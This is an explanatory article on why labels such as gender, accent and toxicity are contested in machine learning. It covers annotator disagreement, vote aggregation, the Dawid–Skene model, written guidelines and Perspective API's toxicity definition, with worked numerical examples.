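# Ambiguous and contested labels in machine learning: gender, accent and toxicity

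## How labels are made, and why some have no agreed correct value

In machine learning, a label is the answer that someone attaches to an item of data, such as "toxic" for a comment, "woman" for a photograph or "Scottish" for a voice recording. Programs that classify text, images or speech mostly learn from large collections of labelled items. Many labels are easy to agree on, such as "bicycle" for a photograph of a bicycle. Gender, accent and toxicity are harder to label because careful, honest people give different answers for the same item, and sometimes disagree about whether a correct answer exists.

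Developers use labels to train a program, which adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels, and to test it, by counting how often its outputs match the labels on items not used in training. Labels also make it possible to audit a program by comparing its mistakes across groups of people. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) audited two versions of Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. One test used template sentences that were either plainly toxic or plainly harmless. The researchers estimated how often a harmless sentence containing a given identity word would score lower than a toxic sentence without it. For the word "homosexual", the estimate was 43% for the early version, which is worse than chance, and 91% for the later one. Both figures depend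 on labels, and Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the labels are reliable, which is not always true.

Audits of face classifiers also depend on labels that people assign. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) cites the best-known audit, in which Buolamwini and Gebru found error rates of up to 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men. To count those errors, someone first had to decide which faces belonged to women.

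Researchers sometimes use one source of labels at several stages of a model's development. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026. Researchers had used its scores as labels, to filter the text that language models learn from, and to evaluate the finished models. A model could therefore learn an error in the scores during training and then be rated highly for reproducing it.

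The people who supply labels, called annotators, are often crowd workers who are paid by the task through an online platform. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers rate a collection of 1.8 million online comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Because any one person may make a mistake, the makers of a dataset usually collect several judgements per item and combine them, a step called aggregation. The result is the gold label, the single answer that users of the dataset treat as correct.

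When annotators disagree, the label is usually decided by majority vote. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) uses 10,753 English tweets, each judged offensive or not by five US annotators, and treats the majority's answer as correct. The dataset also records whether the vote was 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. Earlier classifiers had scored about 0.91 on the unanimous tweets and 0.62 on the 3–2 tweets, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed offensive tweets against false alarms. The drop is presumably due in part to the 3–2 tweets being harder, but it may also be due in part to the labels themselves, since a 3–2 label would have flipped if one annotator in the majority had answered differently.

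The rule for combining annotators' votes also affects the label. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) describes a release of nearly two million comments from the Civil Comments platform in which a label applied if at least half of the annotators chose it. A comment that two out of four annotators called an insult was therefore labelled an insult, which would not have happened under a strict majority rule. Other dataset makers keep more detail about the votes. They may turn two toxic votes out of five into a soft label (40% toxic, 60% not toxic), or publish disaggregated labels, which list each annotator's answer separately.

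### Error, ambiguity and contest

Whether a gold label loses anything important depends on why the annotators disagreed. Sometimes one of them made a mistake. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tweet reading "In a singular voice, art across the world..", which carried the label "offensive". Probably nobody would defend that label after a second look.

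Annotators can also disagree because an item is ambiguous. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, give the example "I will take this bitch out", which could be a threat against a woman or a plan to walk a dog. Two annotators with identical views about hate speech could label it differently because each pictured a different scene, and seeing one more line of the conversation would probably lead them to agree.

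More context would not settle a label when people disagree about the category itself. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers". Everyone understands the sentence, but people dispute whether a generation is the kind of group that hate speech can target. Some items are both ambiguous and contested. "Wow, they are such a great community" may or may not be sarcastic, and readers who agree that it is may still differ over how serious the insult is.

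You can tell the causes apart by asking what would end the disagreement. If the cause was error, a second look would end it. If the item was ambiguous, more information about it would. If the category is contested, the annotators have to decide on a definition, because the item doesn't determine one. The cause is not always clear. Khurana and colleagues point out that whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which looks like missing information, but some readers would object to the word whoever used it.

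Sandri and colleagues had a trained linguist assign a main reason for disagreement to each of 2,574 tweets on which five annotators had split. The linguist attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, meaning the annotators' own beliefs and sensitivities, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and 12 to carelessness. These counts are uncertain because the linguist inferred motives from the text, often just from the fact that a tweet dealt with a divisive subject, and about 40% of the tweets received more than one reason. The count for carelessness is also low partly because the dataset's makers had screened out poor annotators.

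Other work suggests that individual annotators are less consistent than that count implies. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites an experiment in which people who saw the same item again changed their answer about a quarter of the time, across four language tasks. Some of these changes may not be mistakes, since a person can read an ambiguous sentence differently at different times. But they do mean that some of the disagreement between two annotators comes from variation in each person's own answers.

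The survey sorts the sources of disagreement by where they arise:

- **Data.** The text may be noisy or short of context, the language may permit several readings, or the facts needed to judge it may be uncertain.
- **Task.** Instructions may be vague. The layout of the form, the order of the items, fatigue and the fineness of the scale all shift answers, and a detailed rating scale produces more variation than a yes-or-no question.
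- **Annotator.** People bring stable individual leanings, including personality and moral values, as well as experiences that they share with a group. They also make errors, and some rush in order to earn more.

Xu and Jurgens stress that these sources interact, since a text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another. They also separate systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn, from random variation, which it could not. Error fits fairly neatly under annotator, and ambiguity under data. A contested category belongs under both task and annotator, because the task leaves the definition open and annotators apply their own convictions.

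Annotators can disagree even when a label has nothing to do with politics or identity. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) study a task in which annotators label how one sentence relates to the next, such as by cause or contrast. In one passage, the planet has no room for two factions, and "One of them must give way". The label depends on whether "must" expresses a duty or an inevitability. Two experts doing this kind of work can expect to disagree on around 44% of items, but the largest dataset of this kind records an alternative label for under 5% of its items.

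### Gender, accent and toxicity

The word "gender" on a dataset's label may refer to any of four things. Sex concerns biological features such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs. Most people are male or female, and intersex people have features that do not fit either pattern exactly. Self-identified gender is what people say they are, such as a woman, a man or non-binary. Gender expression is how someone dresses, grooms and behaves, measured against what their society expects of women and men. Perceived gender is what an observer or a program assigns from a face or a voice. Someone with short hair and no make-up may be female, call herself a woman, look masculine to some people, and be labelled "man" by a stranger who sees her passport photograph. Quaresmini and Zanotti, who distinguish the first three, complain that companies selling gender classifiers typically do not document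 whether their products are meant to detect sex or gender identity.

Something is socially constructed if it is the product, intended or not, of a social practice. Clothing norms are a clear example, since a society could have had different ones. People disagree about how much further the idea extends. Quaresmini and Zanotti hold that gender is a matter of self-identification, so that someone who perceives herself as a woman is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* reports no consensus, even among feminist philosophers, on which practices construct gender or what belonging to a gender amounts to. It also notes that most ordinary speakers seem to use "sex" and "gender" interchangeably. Some philosophers accept that scholars may give "gender" a social meaning but deny that the everyday words "man" and "woman" have that meaning. According to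 Pew Research Center's *Most Americans are uncomfortable with transgender athletes on sports teams* (2026), 67% of US adults in November 2025 leaned towards the statement that sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, and 31% towards the statement that someone can be a man or a woman even if that differs from their sex at birth. Anyone who writes instructions for labelling gender will therefore adopt a position that many people reject.

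In linguistics, accent means pronunciation, including rhythm and intonation, while dialect also includes grammar and vocabulary. A Glaswegian reading a news bulletin aloud may have a Scottish accent even though the text is in standard English. In *Everyone has an accent* (2023), Markl and Lai object to the distinction between "accented" and "unaccented" speech that they found in papers from Interspeech, a large speech-technology conference. In most of the fifteen studies that asked listeners to rate accents, the scale ran from "no accent" to "strong" or "heavy". One study sorted speakers into those who sounded native ("US, UK, Australian"), those who sounded like learners ("Korean, Japanese, Philippine"), and those with an Indian accent, from "subtle" to "very thick". The sounds are physically present in the recording, but society supplies the baseline from which some of them count as deviations,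 and the associations with class, region or nationality that come with the name of an accent.

Toxicity is the loosest of the three terms. Jigsaw's definition covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech, by contrast, attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Calling another commenter a moron over a parking dispute is toxic but not hate speech. A calmly worded case for expelling a religious minority could be hate speech without being rude. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that set out to measure hate speech but reported Perspective's toxicity score without mentioning the difference. These labels depend partly on convention, including norms about what counts as rude, which vary with the company and the setting, and decisions about which groups deserve protection.

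### From concept to instrument

Social scientists have dealt with disputed categories for decades, and some machine-learning researchers have borrowed their method. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts with a person's height, a measurement almost nobody disputes. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors are not biased in one direction, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Even so, someone must decide whether shoes and hair count, and standing height may not be a relevant measure for a wheelchair user. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers have to infer it from evidence such as income and education, and each choice of evidence is an assumption that can be wrong. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats toxicity and social categories as the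 same kind of unobservable quantity. It gives the example of a hiring tool that measures employee quality by past salary and so reproduces existing pay gaps in its scores.

Averaging height measurements works because the readings scatter around one true height. If annotators disagree because they hold different definitions of toxicity, recruiting more of them gives a more precise estimate of how popular each definition is among the kind of people recruited. A different pool would give a different figure, and neither would be a true value in the way a person's height is.

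*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into steps. Researchers start with a concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. From it they select a construct, an explicit definition that ties the word to observable things (the paper calls this the systematized concept). They then build an instrument, which includes the written guidelines, the choice of annotators and the rule for combining answers. They apply the instrument to data to get measurements, and finally examine whether those measurements are good.

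Wallach and colleagues' running example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers first choose the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then list linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The instrument is the procedure for scoring a text, in which annotators count these patterns and the counts are added up. If the list omits common slurs, the fault lies in the construct, whereas if annotators overlook an animal comparison that is on the list, it lies in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues want to discuss the two separately, partly so that people who know nothing about classifiers can join the discussion about definitions. Jacobs and Wallach go further, arguing that disputes over how to understand a contested construct are disputes about values, which people should conduct openly instead of hiding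 them in mathematics.

Perspective has both kinds of fault, one in the instrument and one in the construct. Its published definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme accepted either condition alone, so an insult that was unlikely to drive anyone away could still be labelled toxic. They also question the construct, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, which suggests that such posts keep some readers engaged.

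### What an agreement score leaves out

Dataset makers commonly report how much their annotators agreed, and many use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 100 comments.

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: toxic** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: not toxic** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

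The two annotators agree on 10 + 70 = 80 of the 100 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each says "toxic" 20% of the time. If they had labeled at random in those proportions, both would have said "toxic" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the comments and "not toxic" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. This score is rather poor despite the 80% agreement because most comments are harmless, and two people who say "not toxic" most of the time will often agree by chance. If each annotator had called half of the comments toxic, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

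Kappa does not show why A and B disagreed on those twenty comments. They may have been tired, the comments may all have been sarcastic, or A may count insults to politicians as toxic while B does not. The table could be the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If A had called all twenty comments toxic and B had called none of them toxic, that would suggest that A has a lower threshold, but kappa would rise only slightly, to 0.41. A high kappa also does not establish that the labels are correct. Two annotators who both take short hair to mean "man" will agree when they mislabel photographs of women with short hair.

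People who accept all of this still draw five different conclusions about what to do. Some think each item has a correct label and try to estimate it from annotators' imperfect votes. Others want the makers of a dataset to write down a definition and have all annotators apply it, even those who disagree with it. Perspectivists would keep every annotator's judgement and train models to reproduce the differences. Some would let people choose the labels that describe them, such as gender. Finally, some critics argue that nobody should assign certain labels at all.

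## The view that each item has one correct label

On the first view, every item has a correct label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. If four people call a comment harmless and a fifth calls it toxic, at least one of them has made a mistake. The dataset maker has to work out who is wrong without spending too much on annotation.

This view has a good deal in its favour. Labelling is repetitive and often badly paid, and people get tired, miss a "not", press the wrong button and guess when they can't decide. Disagreement is also weak evidence that a question has no correct answer. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had researchers read 41 papers and record how each paper's labelling was organised, including who the annotators were, how many there were and whether they had been trained. Some of these questions took judgement, but many, such as the number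 of annotators, have one answer that a reader can look up. The researchers' agreement was still only 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa.

Supporters can also point out that systems need a decision. A moderator has to leave a comment up or take it down, and a test needs an answer key. This is a good reason to settle on one label, but it doesn't show that the label is correct.

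### How much of the disagreement is error

If annotators disagree mainly because they make mistakes or guess, they should contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other. The earlier figure of a quarter of answers changing comes from *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), which gave US crowd workers 50 items from each of four language tasks, then the same items again two weeks later. On the offensive-language task, the 16 people who completed everything repeated their own answer 74.4% of the time, while two different people gave the same answer 68.3% of the time. So annotators contradicted themselves about four-fifths as often as they contradicted each other.

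If each person either had a settled opinion of a comment or tossed a coin, the 74.4% figure would mean that they tossed a coin on about half of the comments, since a coin toss matches the earlier answer half of the time. A few bad workers can't explain the result. Every participant had a perfect approval record on the platform, and across the four tasks the most consistent participant repeated 81.5% of their answers and the least consistent repeated 67.5%.

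Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked items on which earlier annotators had split, so the rate for ordinary comments is probably a lot lower. They also hoped to tell subjective items from ambiguous ones. They expected annotators to disagree with each other on subjective items but keep their own answers, and to change their own answers on ambiguous ones. Two experts sorted the items by hand to check this, but they agreed poorly with each other (a kappa of 0.26 on the offensive-language items), and their sorting was not significantly related to how stable the answers were. The experiment therefore shows that individual annotators change their answers, but it doesn't explain why.

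A more direct approach is to ask annotators whether they were wrong. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a short explanation for every label. At least a month later, each judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed.

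In one pair, the first sentence was about a newspaper price that might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was about a price of up to $5. One annotator had answered "false" because the text mentioned cents and not dollars. After rereading the pair, this annotator rejected their own explanation, presumably because a low minimum doesn't limit the maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted it.

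Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues then dropped a label if none of the annotators who had given it still stood by it. This cut the number of distinct labels from 878 to 749 and raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha. By the annotators' own judgment, then, about one label in seven was a mistake. Yet pairs of sentences still had an average of 1.5 labels that at least one annotator stood by. Agreement reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only what at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but this result is less informative because removing unpopular answers is bound to raise agreement.

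Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same judgements to see whether the annotators behaved as if they all aimed at one truth. If they did, a judge's decision to accept a label should have depended mostly on the item, since some items are hard for everybody. It depended slightly more on the judge. The standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items and 0.48 between particular pairings of labeller and judge. They conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a shared one.

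That seems a strong conclusion to draw from four people. The items mattered nearly as much as the judges, and a judge who accepts almost everything may just be lenient. Chew and colleagues concede that two annotators may keep accepting each other's reasoning because they share a bad habit, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences.

Wrong labels also survive into finished datasets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample if there were too many to check. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and found 2,916 errors among 50,000 images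 in ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

Some of these labels are not clearly errors. For 1,428 of the ImageNet images, most workers agreed with the replacement that the program suggested. For another 597, most thought that both the old label and the suggested one applied. For 293, most thought that neither did, and for 598 no answer had a majority. Among film reviews labelled positive or negative, workers agreed on a correction for only 173 of 725 supposed errors. Workers therefore agreed on a replacement for about half of the supposed errors about what a photograph showed, but for under a quarter of those about what a reviewer felt.

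Labeling errors are common enough that a dataset maker who trusted every label would keep many wrong ones. The next problem is how to remove them.

### Votes, experts and exclusions

The case for majority vote is that random mistakes tend to cancel out. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five annotators, this rises to 94.2%.

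Adding votes helps correct mistakes that annotators make separately, but by the same arithmetic it makes the label less accurate when most of them are likely to make the same mistake. If an insult is in a dialect that few of the annotators speak, each might have a 40% chance of recognising it. A majority of five would then recognise it only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

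Most dataset makers who explain how they resolved disagreements used a vote. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), 34% of labelling datasets relied on majority voting, and in 14% someone went through the labels by hand. The publications for 46% did not report the method clearly or at all. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, whose main audit covers 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025, also found that authors often don't report how they settled disagreements.

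In expert adjudication, an expert decides the label instead of a majority vote. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used this method for their own 41 papers. Two people labelled each task independently and discussed their differences, and a third person decided whatever they could not resolve. This cost about €6,300 in staff time for 72 tasks, so it would probably be too expensive for a million comments. Adjudication makes most sense when the adjudicator knows something that the annotators don't, such as the dialect in which an insult is written. If annotators disagree over whether an insult to a politician should count as toxic, it is less clear what expertise the adjudicator would need.

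An expert can also label the same material differently on different occasions. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, such as "contact" or "exchange". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement between attempts on the functions was low (kappa of 0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had invented the scheme. This is one person doing an unusually open-ended task. The changes were also systematic, since in two of the myths the expert tended to begin the same function one step earlier or later than before.

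A third method is to remove unreliable annotators. Dataset makers often mix in items whose answers they already know and drop the people who fail them. They can also drop people who seldom agree with the rest. Both checks catch people who click at random, but they may also catch a careful person with an unusual idea of what counts as offensive. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues argue that this makes agreement a bad test of quality, and propose checking whether each annotator's own answers are consistent with one another. A careful dissenter could pass that test, but someone who presses "not toxic" every time could too, so other checks are also needed.

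### The Dawid and Skene model

Majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. Weighting annotators by their accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy seems to require the correct answers, which the dataset maker is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the annotators' accuracy and the correct answers together. Their problem came from medicine, where it is natural to suppose that a patient has one true history, even if several doctors take it and write down different things.

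In the model, each item has a true label that nobody observes. Each label has a prevalence, the share of all items to which it truly applies. Each annotator has an error table, which gives the probability of every possible answer for every possible true label. If the only labels are toxic and non-toxic, two numbers are enough to fill in the table: the share of toxic items that the annotator labels toxic and the share of non-toxic items that the annotator labels non-toxic.

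The estimation then goes back and forth between labels and tables:

1. Start with a rough guess at every item's label, such as the share of annotators who called it toxic.
2. Take those guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gave each answer to toxic items and to other items. This fills in the error tables and the prevalence.
3. Take the tables and the prevalence as correct, and use them to recalculate the probability that each item is toxic.
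4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop moving.

This is a case of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure".

In an example of step 3, 20% of comments are toxic and three annotators label a single comment. Annotators A and B each correctly label 70% of toxic comments and 90% of non-toxic ones, and both label this comment non-toxic. Annotator C correctly labels 90% of toxic comments but only 60% of non-toxic ones, and labels this comment toxic.

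| | If the comment is toxic | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A says "not toxic" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B says "not toxic" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C says "toxic" | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Product** | **0.0162** | **0.2592** |

Each column shows the prevalence multiplied by the probability of the three answers. The probability that the comment is toxic is the first product divided by the sum of the two, or 0.0162 / 0.2754 ≈ 0.06. Counting votes would have given one third. C's vote has little effect because C says "toxic" readily. It multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, whereas the same answer from A would have multiplied them by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7.

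The model's answer matches the majority's here, but the two can differ. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through an item on which two weaker annotators choose the rarer of two categories and a stronger one chooses the other. The model assigns the majority's answer a probability of only 0.11.

The model also handles some kinds of bad annotator well. If an annotator labels 90% of comments "toxic" regardless of content, that label is equally likely for toxic and non-toxic comments, so it doesn't affect the result. A strict annotator is still useful if the strictness is predictable, because the model can correct for it.

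Passonneau and Carpenter tried the model on the senses of 45 English words, with up to 25 crowd workers labelling each sentence, for less than half the cost of conventional annotation. The model assigned a high probability to most of the labels, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. This is probably the best evidence that an item can have a correct label even when annotators often disagree about it. But the model assumes that every sentence uses exactly one of the listed senses, so its probabilities cannot be evidence for that assumption.

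Given all this, it's a little surprising how rarely people use the model. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* found only two publications that did.

### Where C's error rates come from

Step 2 calculated C's error rates by comparing C's answers with labels derived from the annotators' own answers, so nobody compared C's answers with the truth.

Suppose the model classifies 20 comments as toxic and 80 as not toxic. C labelled 18 of the 20 as toxic, a detection rate of 90%, and 32 of the 80, a false-alarm rate of 40%. If those 32 comments were all insults to politicians, which C regards as toxic and A and B do not, then C applied one definition consistently to all 32, but the error table still counts them as false alarms.

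If most of the other annotators had shared C's definition, the model would probably have counted the 32 insults as toxic, making 52 toxic comments in all. C would then have detected 50 of the 52 with no false alarms. A's detection rate would have dropped from 70% to 27%, because A detected 14 of the original 20 and none of the insults. Both scores would have changed even though A and C gave the same answers. The model therefore rates annotators who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable, and which view is in the minority depends on who signed up for the work.

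Passonneau and Carpenter note that in the extreme case where too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers, the model can't separate true labels from false ones. The same limit applies to honest mistakes. Someone who believes that insults to politicians really are toxic, and that most people are wrong about this, still believes each item has a correct label but has no reason to expect this model to find it.

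For contested categories, three of the model's assumptions fail:

- **There is one true label.** A and C have different definitions in mind, so they are answering different questions.
- **Annotators err independently.** The calculation above multiplies A's 0.3 by B's 0.3 as if these were separate pieces of evidence. If B shares A's definition and would always answer as A does, B's vote adds nothing. Leaving it out raises the probability that the comment is toxic from 0.06 to 0.16.
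- **An annotator's error rates are the same for every item.** C's false-alarm rate of 40% is an average of 100% on insults to politicians and zero on everything else. When C calls some other comment toxic, even A and B ought to take that very seriously, but the model gives it the same low weight as before.

Some later models in this family do better on the third point. Xu and Jurgens describe how these models allow for differences in item difficulty or in how well an annotator knows each topic. The models still estimate a single label per item, so they treat C's definition as a gap in C's knowledge.

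### A separate truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, address this problem while keeping the idea of correct labels. In their model, each item has one correct label for each group of annotators. Each annotator has a competence score, the probability that they give their own group's label on any item. Otherwise, they answer from personal habit, which Ivey and colleagues call spamming regardless of intent. An annotator who disagrees with the overall majority but agrees with their own group can therefore still have a high score.

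The first test of NUTMEG used simulated annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another. Its competence scores correlated with the true ones at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes a single truth per item. The comparison somewhat favors NUTMEG because the simulated annotators behaved just as it assumes real ones do, with one fixed opinion per group and random answers otherwise.

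Smaller groups needed more labels per item to be represented. With a minority of 30%, five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's opinion 92% of the time. With a minority of 10%, matching that rate would have taken more than 15 labels per item, because with fewer labels, few or no members of the group would have labeled many of the items.

Ivey and colleagues then used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. They trained separate classifiers on NUTMEG labels, MACE labels, majority votes and the raw answers, and scored each classifier by how closely its predicted probabilities matched the spread of answers within each group. The NUTMEG labels gave the best results for politeness, but none of the methods differed significantly for offensiveness.

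Ivey and colleagues take the second result to mean that these groups did not differ systematically in what they found offensive. Results from other studies are mixed on how closely such ratings follow demographic lines. When Ivey and colleagues read the examples, they found a different kind of disagreement. For instance, some annotators might object to an encouraging remark because it contained a swear word.

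If annotators differ over swearing in ways unrelated to their gender or age, NUTMEG treats disagreement within each group as error, just as Dawid and Skene's model does across all annotators. A woman who finds a joke harmless when most of the other women do not gets a lower competence score. The dataset maker could divide the groups further, perhaps by attitude to swearing, but each division requires more labels. If every group contained only one person, no annotator could be wrong about an item, and the only detectable errors would be people contradicting themselves, which Abercrombie and colleagues measured.

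## The view that a written definition settles the label

On the second view, a contested category becomes usable once someone responsible writes down a definition and annotators apply it, whether or not they agree with it. Annotator C, who counts insults to politicians as toxic, would not have been a problem on this view if the dataset maker had said beforehand whether such insults count.

Supporters don't have to claim that the definition captures what toxicity really is. People disagree about when a child becomes an adult, and some 16-year-olds are more mature than some 25-year-olds. Many countries nevertheless set the age at 18, so a birth certificate settles almost every case. Governments do something similar when they define sex or gender for official purposes. The age of 18 may be a poor guide to maturity, but everyone can look up the rule, follow it, and campaign to change it.

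The comparison also suggests that a definition helps only to the extent that its terms are easier to agree on than the word it defines. People rarely dispute a date of birth, but if a dataset maker defines toxicity as rudeness, annotators may disagree about rudeness as much as they did about toxicity.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of labelling. In prescriptive annotation, annotators must apply one written definition, whatever they think themselves, which is what a social media company needs to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, they give their own judgement, which is what a researcher needs to learn what people find hateful. Röttger and colleagues criticise dataset makers who choose neither. If the instructions are vague, some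 annotators will try to work out what the dataset maker wants and others will say what they think, so the labels won't reliably reflect either a single rule or the annotators' own opinions.

The choice between descriptive and prescriptive annotation affects what disagreement means. In descriptive annotation, two different answers may reflect two opinions or one mistake, and there is no written standard for telling which. In prescriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues call disagreement "a call to action". The dataset maker corrects the label if an annotator misapplied the guidelines, or rewrites the guidelines if they don't cover the case properly. Dawid and Skene's model is also easier to defend for prescriptive annotation, because all the annotators are at least trying to answer the same question.

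A written definition settles the label only if annotators can set their own views aside. To test whether they can, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
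| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The descriptive group's kappa of 0.20 implies that people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time, so the group's 73.9% agreement was only about 7 percentage points above chance.

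The control group is probably the most informative of the three. Its members had a definition, but they agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their opinions, and there was no systematic difference between the two groups in which posts caused disagreement. Röttger and colleagues infer that the control group mostly fell back on their own views. If so, a dataset maker who gives annotators a sentence or two of definition may be collecting their personal opinions without knowing it.

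The experiment used only 200 posts, all from one collection, and even with detailed guidelines, any two annotators disagreed on about one post in sixteen. The high kappa also doesn't show that the guidelines were good.

### Splitting a category into questions

If disagreement shows that a definition is unclear, the dataset maker still has to find out which part, and annotators' final labels don't help much with this. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) splits each category into yes-or-no questions and examines the votes on each question separately.

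Their example involves procurement experts who wanted to sort sentences in sales documents by the reason each gives for buying something: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, or obligation and safety. Sentences that give no reason went into a fourth category. The experts wrote three yes-or-no criteria for each of the first three categories, and five language models applied all nine to 4,699 sentences.

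For each criterion, Rair and colleagues looked only at sentences where at least one of the five models had marked it as present. Otherwise a rare criterion would have looked very clear just because all the models usually marked it absent. All five models marked "perceived quality" as present in 45% of these sentences and split three to two, in either direction, on 23%. For "mandatory requirement", they were unanimous on only 20% and split three to two on 38%. Rair and colleagues think this is because the criterion didn't specify whether "mandatory" meant required by law, by contract or in practice. The experts could fix that by adding a line to the guidelines.

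They also found that, of the sentences that fitted any of the three categories, 44.6% fitted at least two. Better wording would not fix this problem. For example, a sentence claiming that a product "runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" gives both a performance reason and a user-experience reason. The experts had not said which reason should take priority, so two annotators could answer all nine questions identically and still pick different categories. The experts would have to add a rule for breaking ties or allow a sentence to have several labels.

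The 44.6% is a generous count, since one model's vote was enough to put a sentence in a category, and models trained on similar text may label sentences in similar ways. But the method did find a distinction that people struggle with. When five human experts sorted 389 of the sentences, they split between performance and user experience on 37.5% of the relevant ones, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the other two pairs of categories. The votes can't show whether a criterion is badly worded or whether annotators understand it but hold different views, and Rair and colleagues leave that for the designers to judge.

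Separate answers are also useful if someone later wants to change the definition. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 30 are rude, 20 are likely to drive people away from a discussion, and 15 are both. If toxicity requires both features, 15 comments are toxic. If either is enough, 35 are. A dataset maker who has both answers for each comment can calculate either figure, but one who only asked whether each comment was toxic can't recover the separate answers.

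### What happened to Perspective's definition

Jigsaw faced this choice with Perspective API. The public definition of toxicity required both features but the annotation scheme accepted either, so anyone who relied on the definition was using labels for a broader category than the one it described. Supporters of written definitions can fairly say that Jigsaw failed to apply its definition, and that somebody would have caught this if Jigsaw had treated the definition as binding.

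Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and offered it for free. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 18 were critiques, 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers or human labels, and 140 used it as a measuring instrument. Of those 140, 50 studied online discussion, 29 filtered text for training language models, and 61 evaluated language models.

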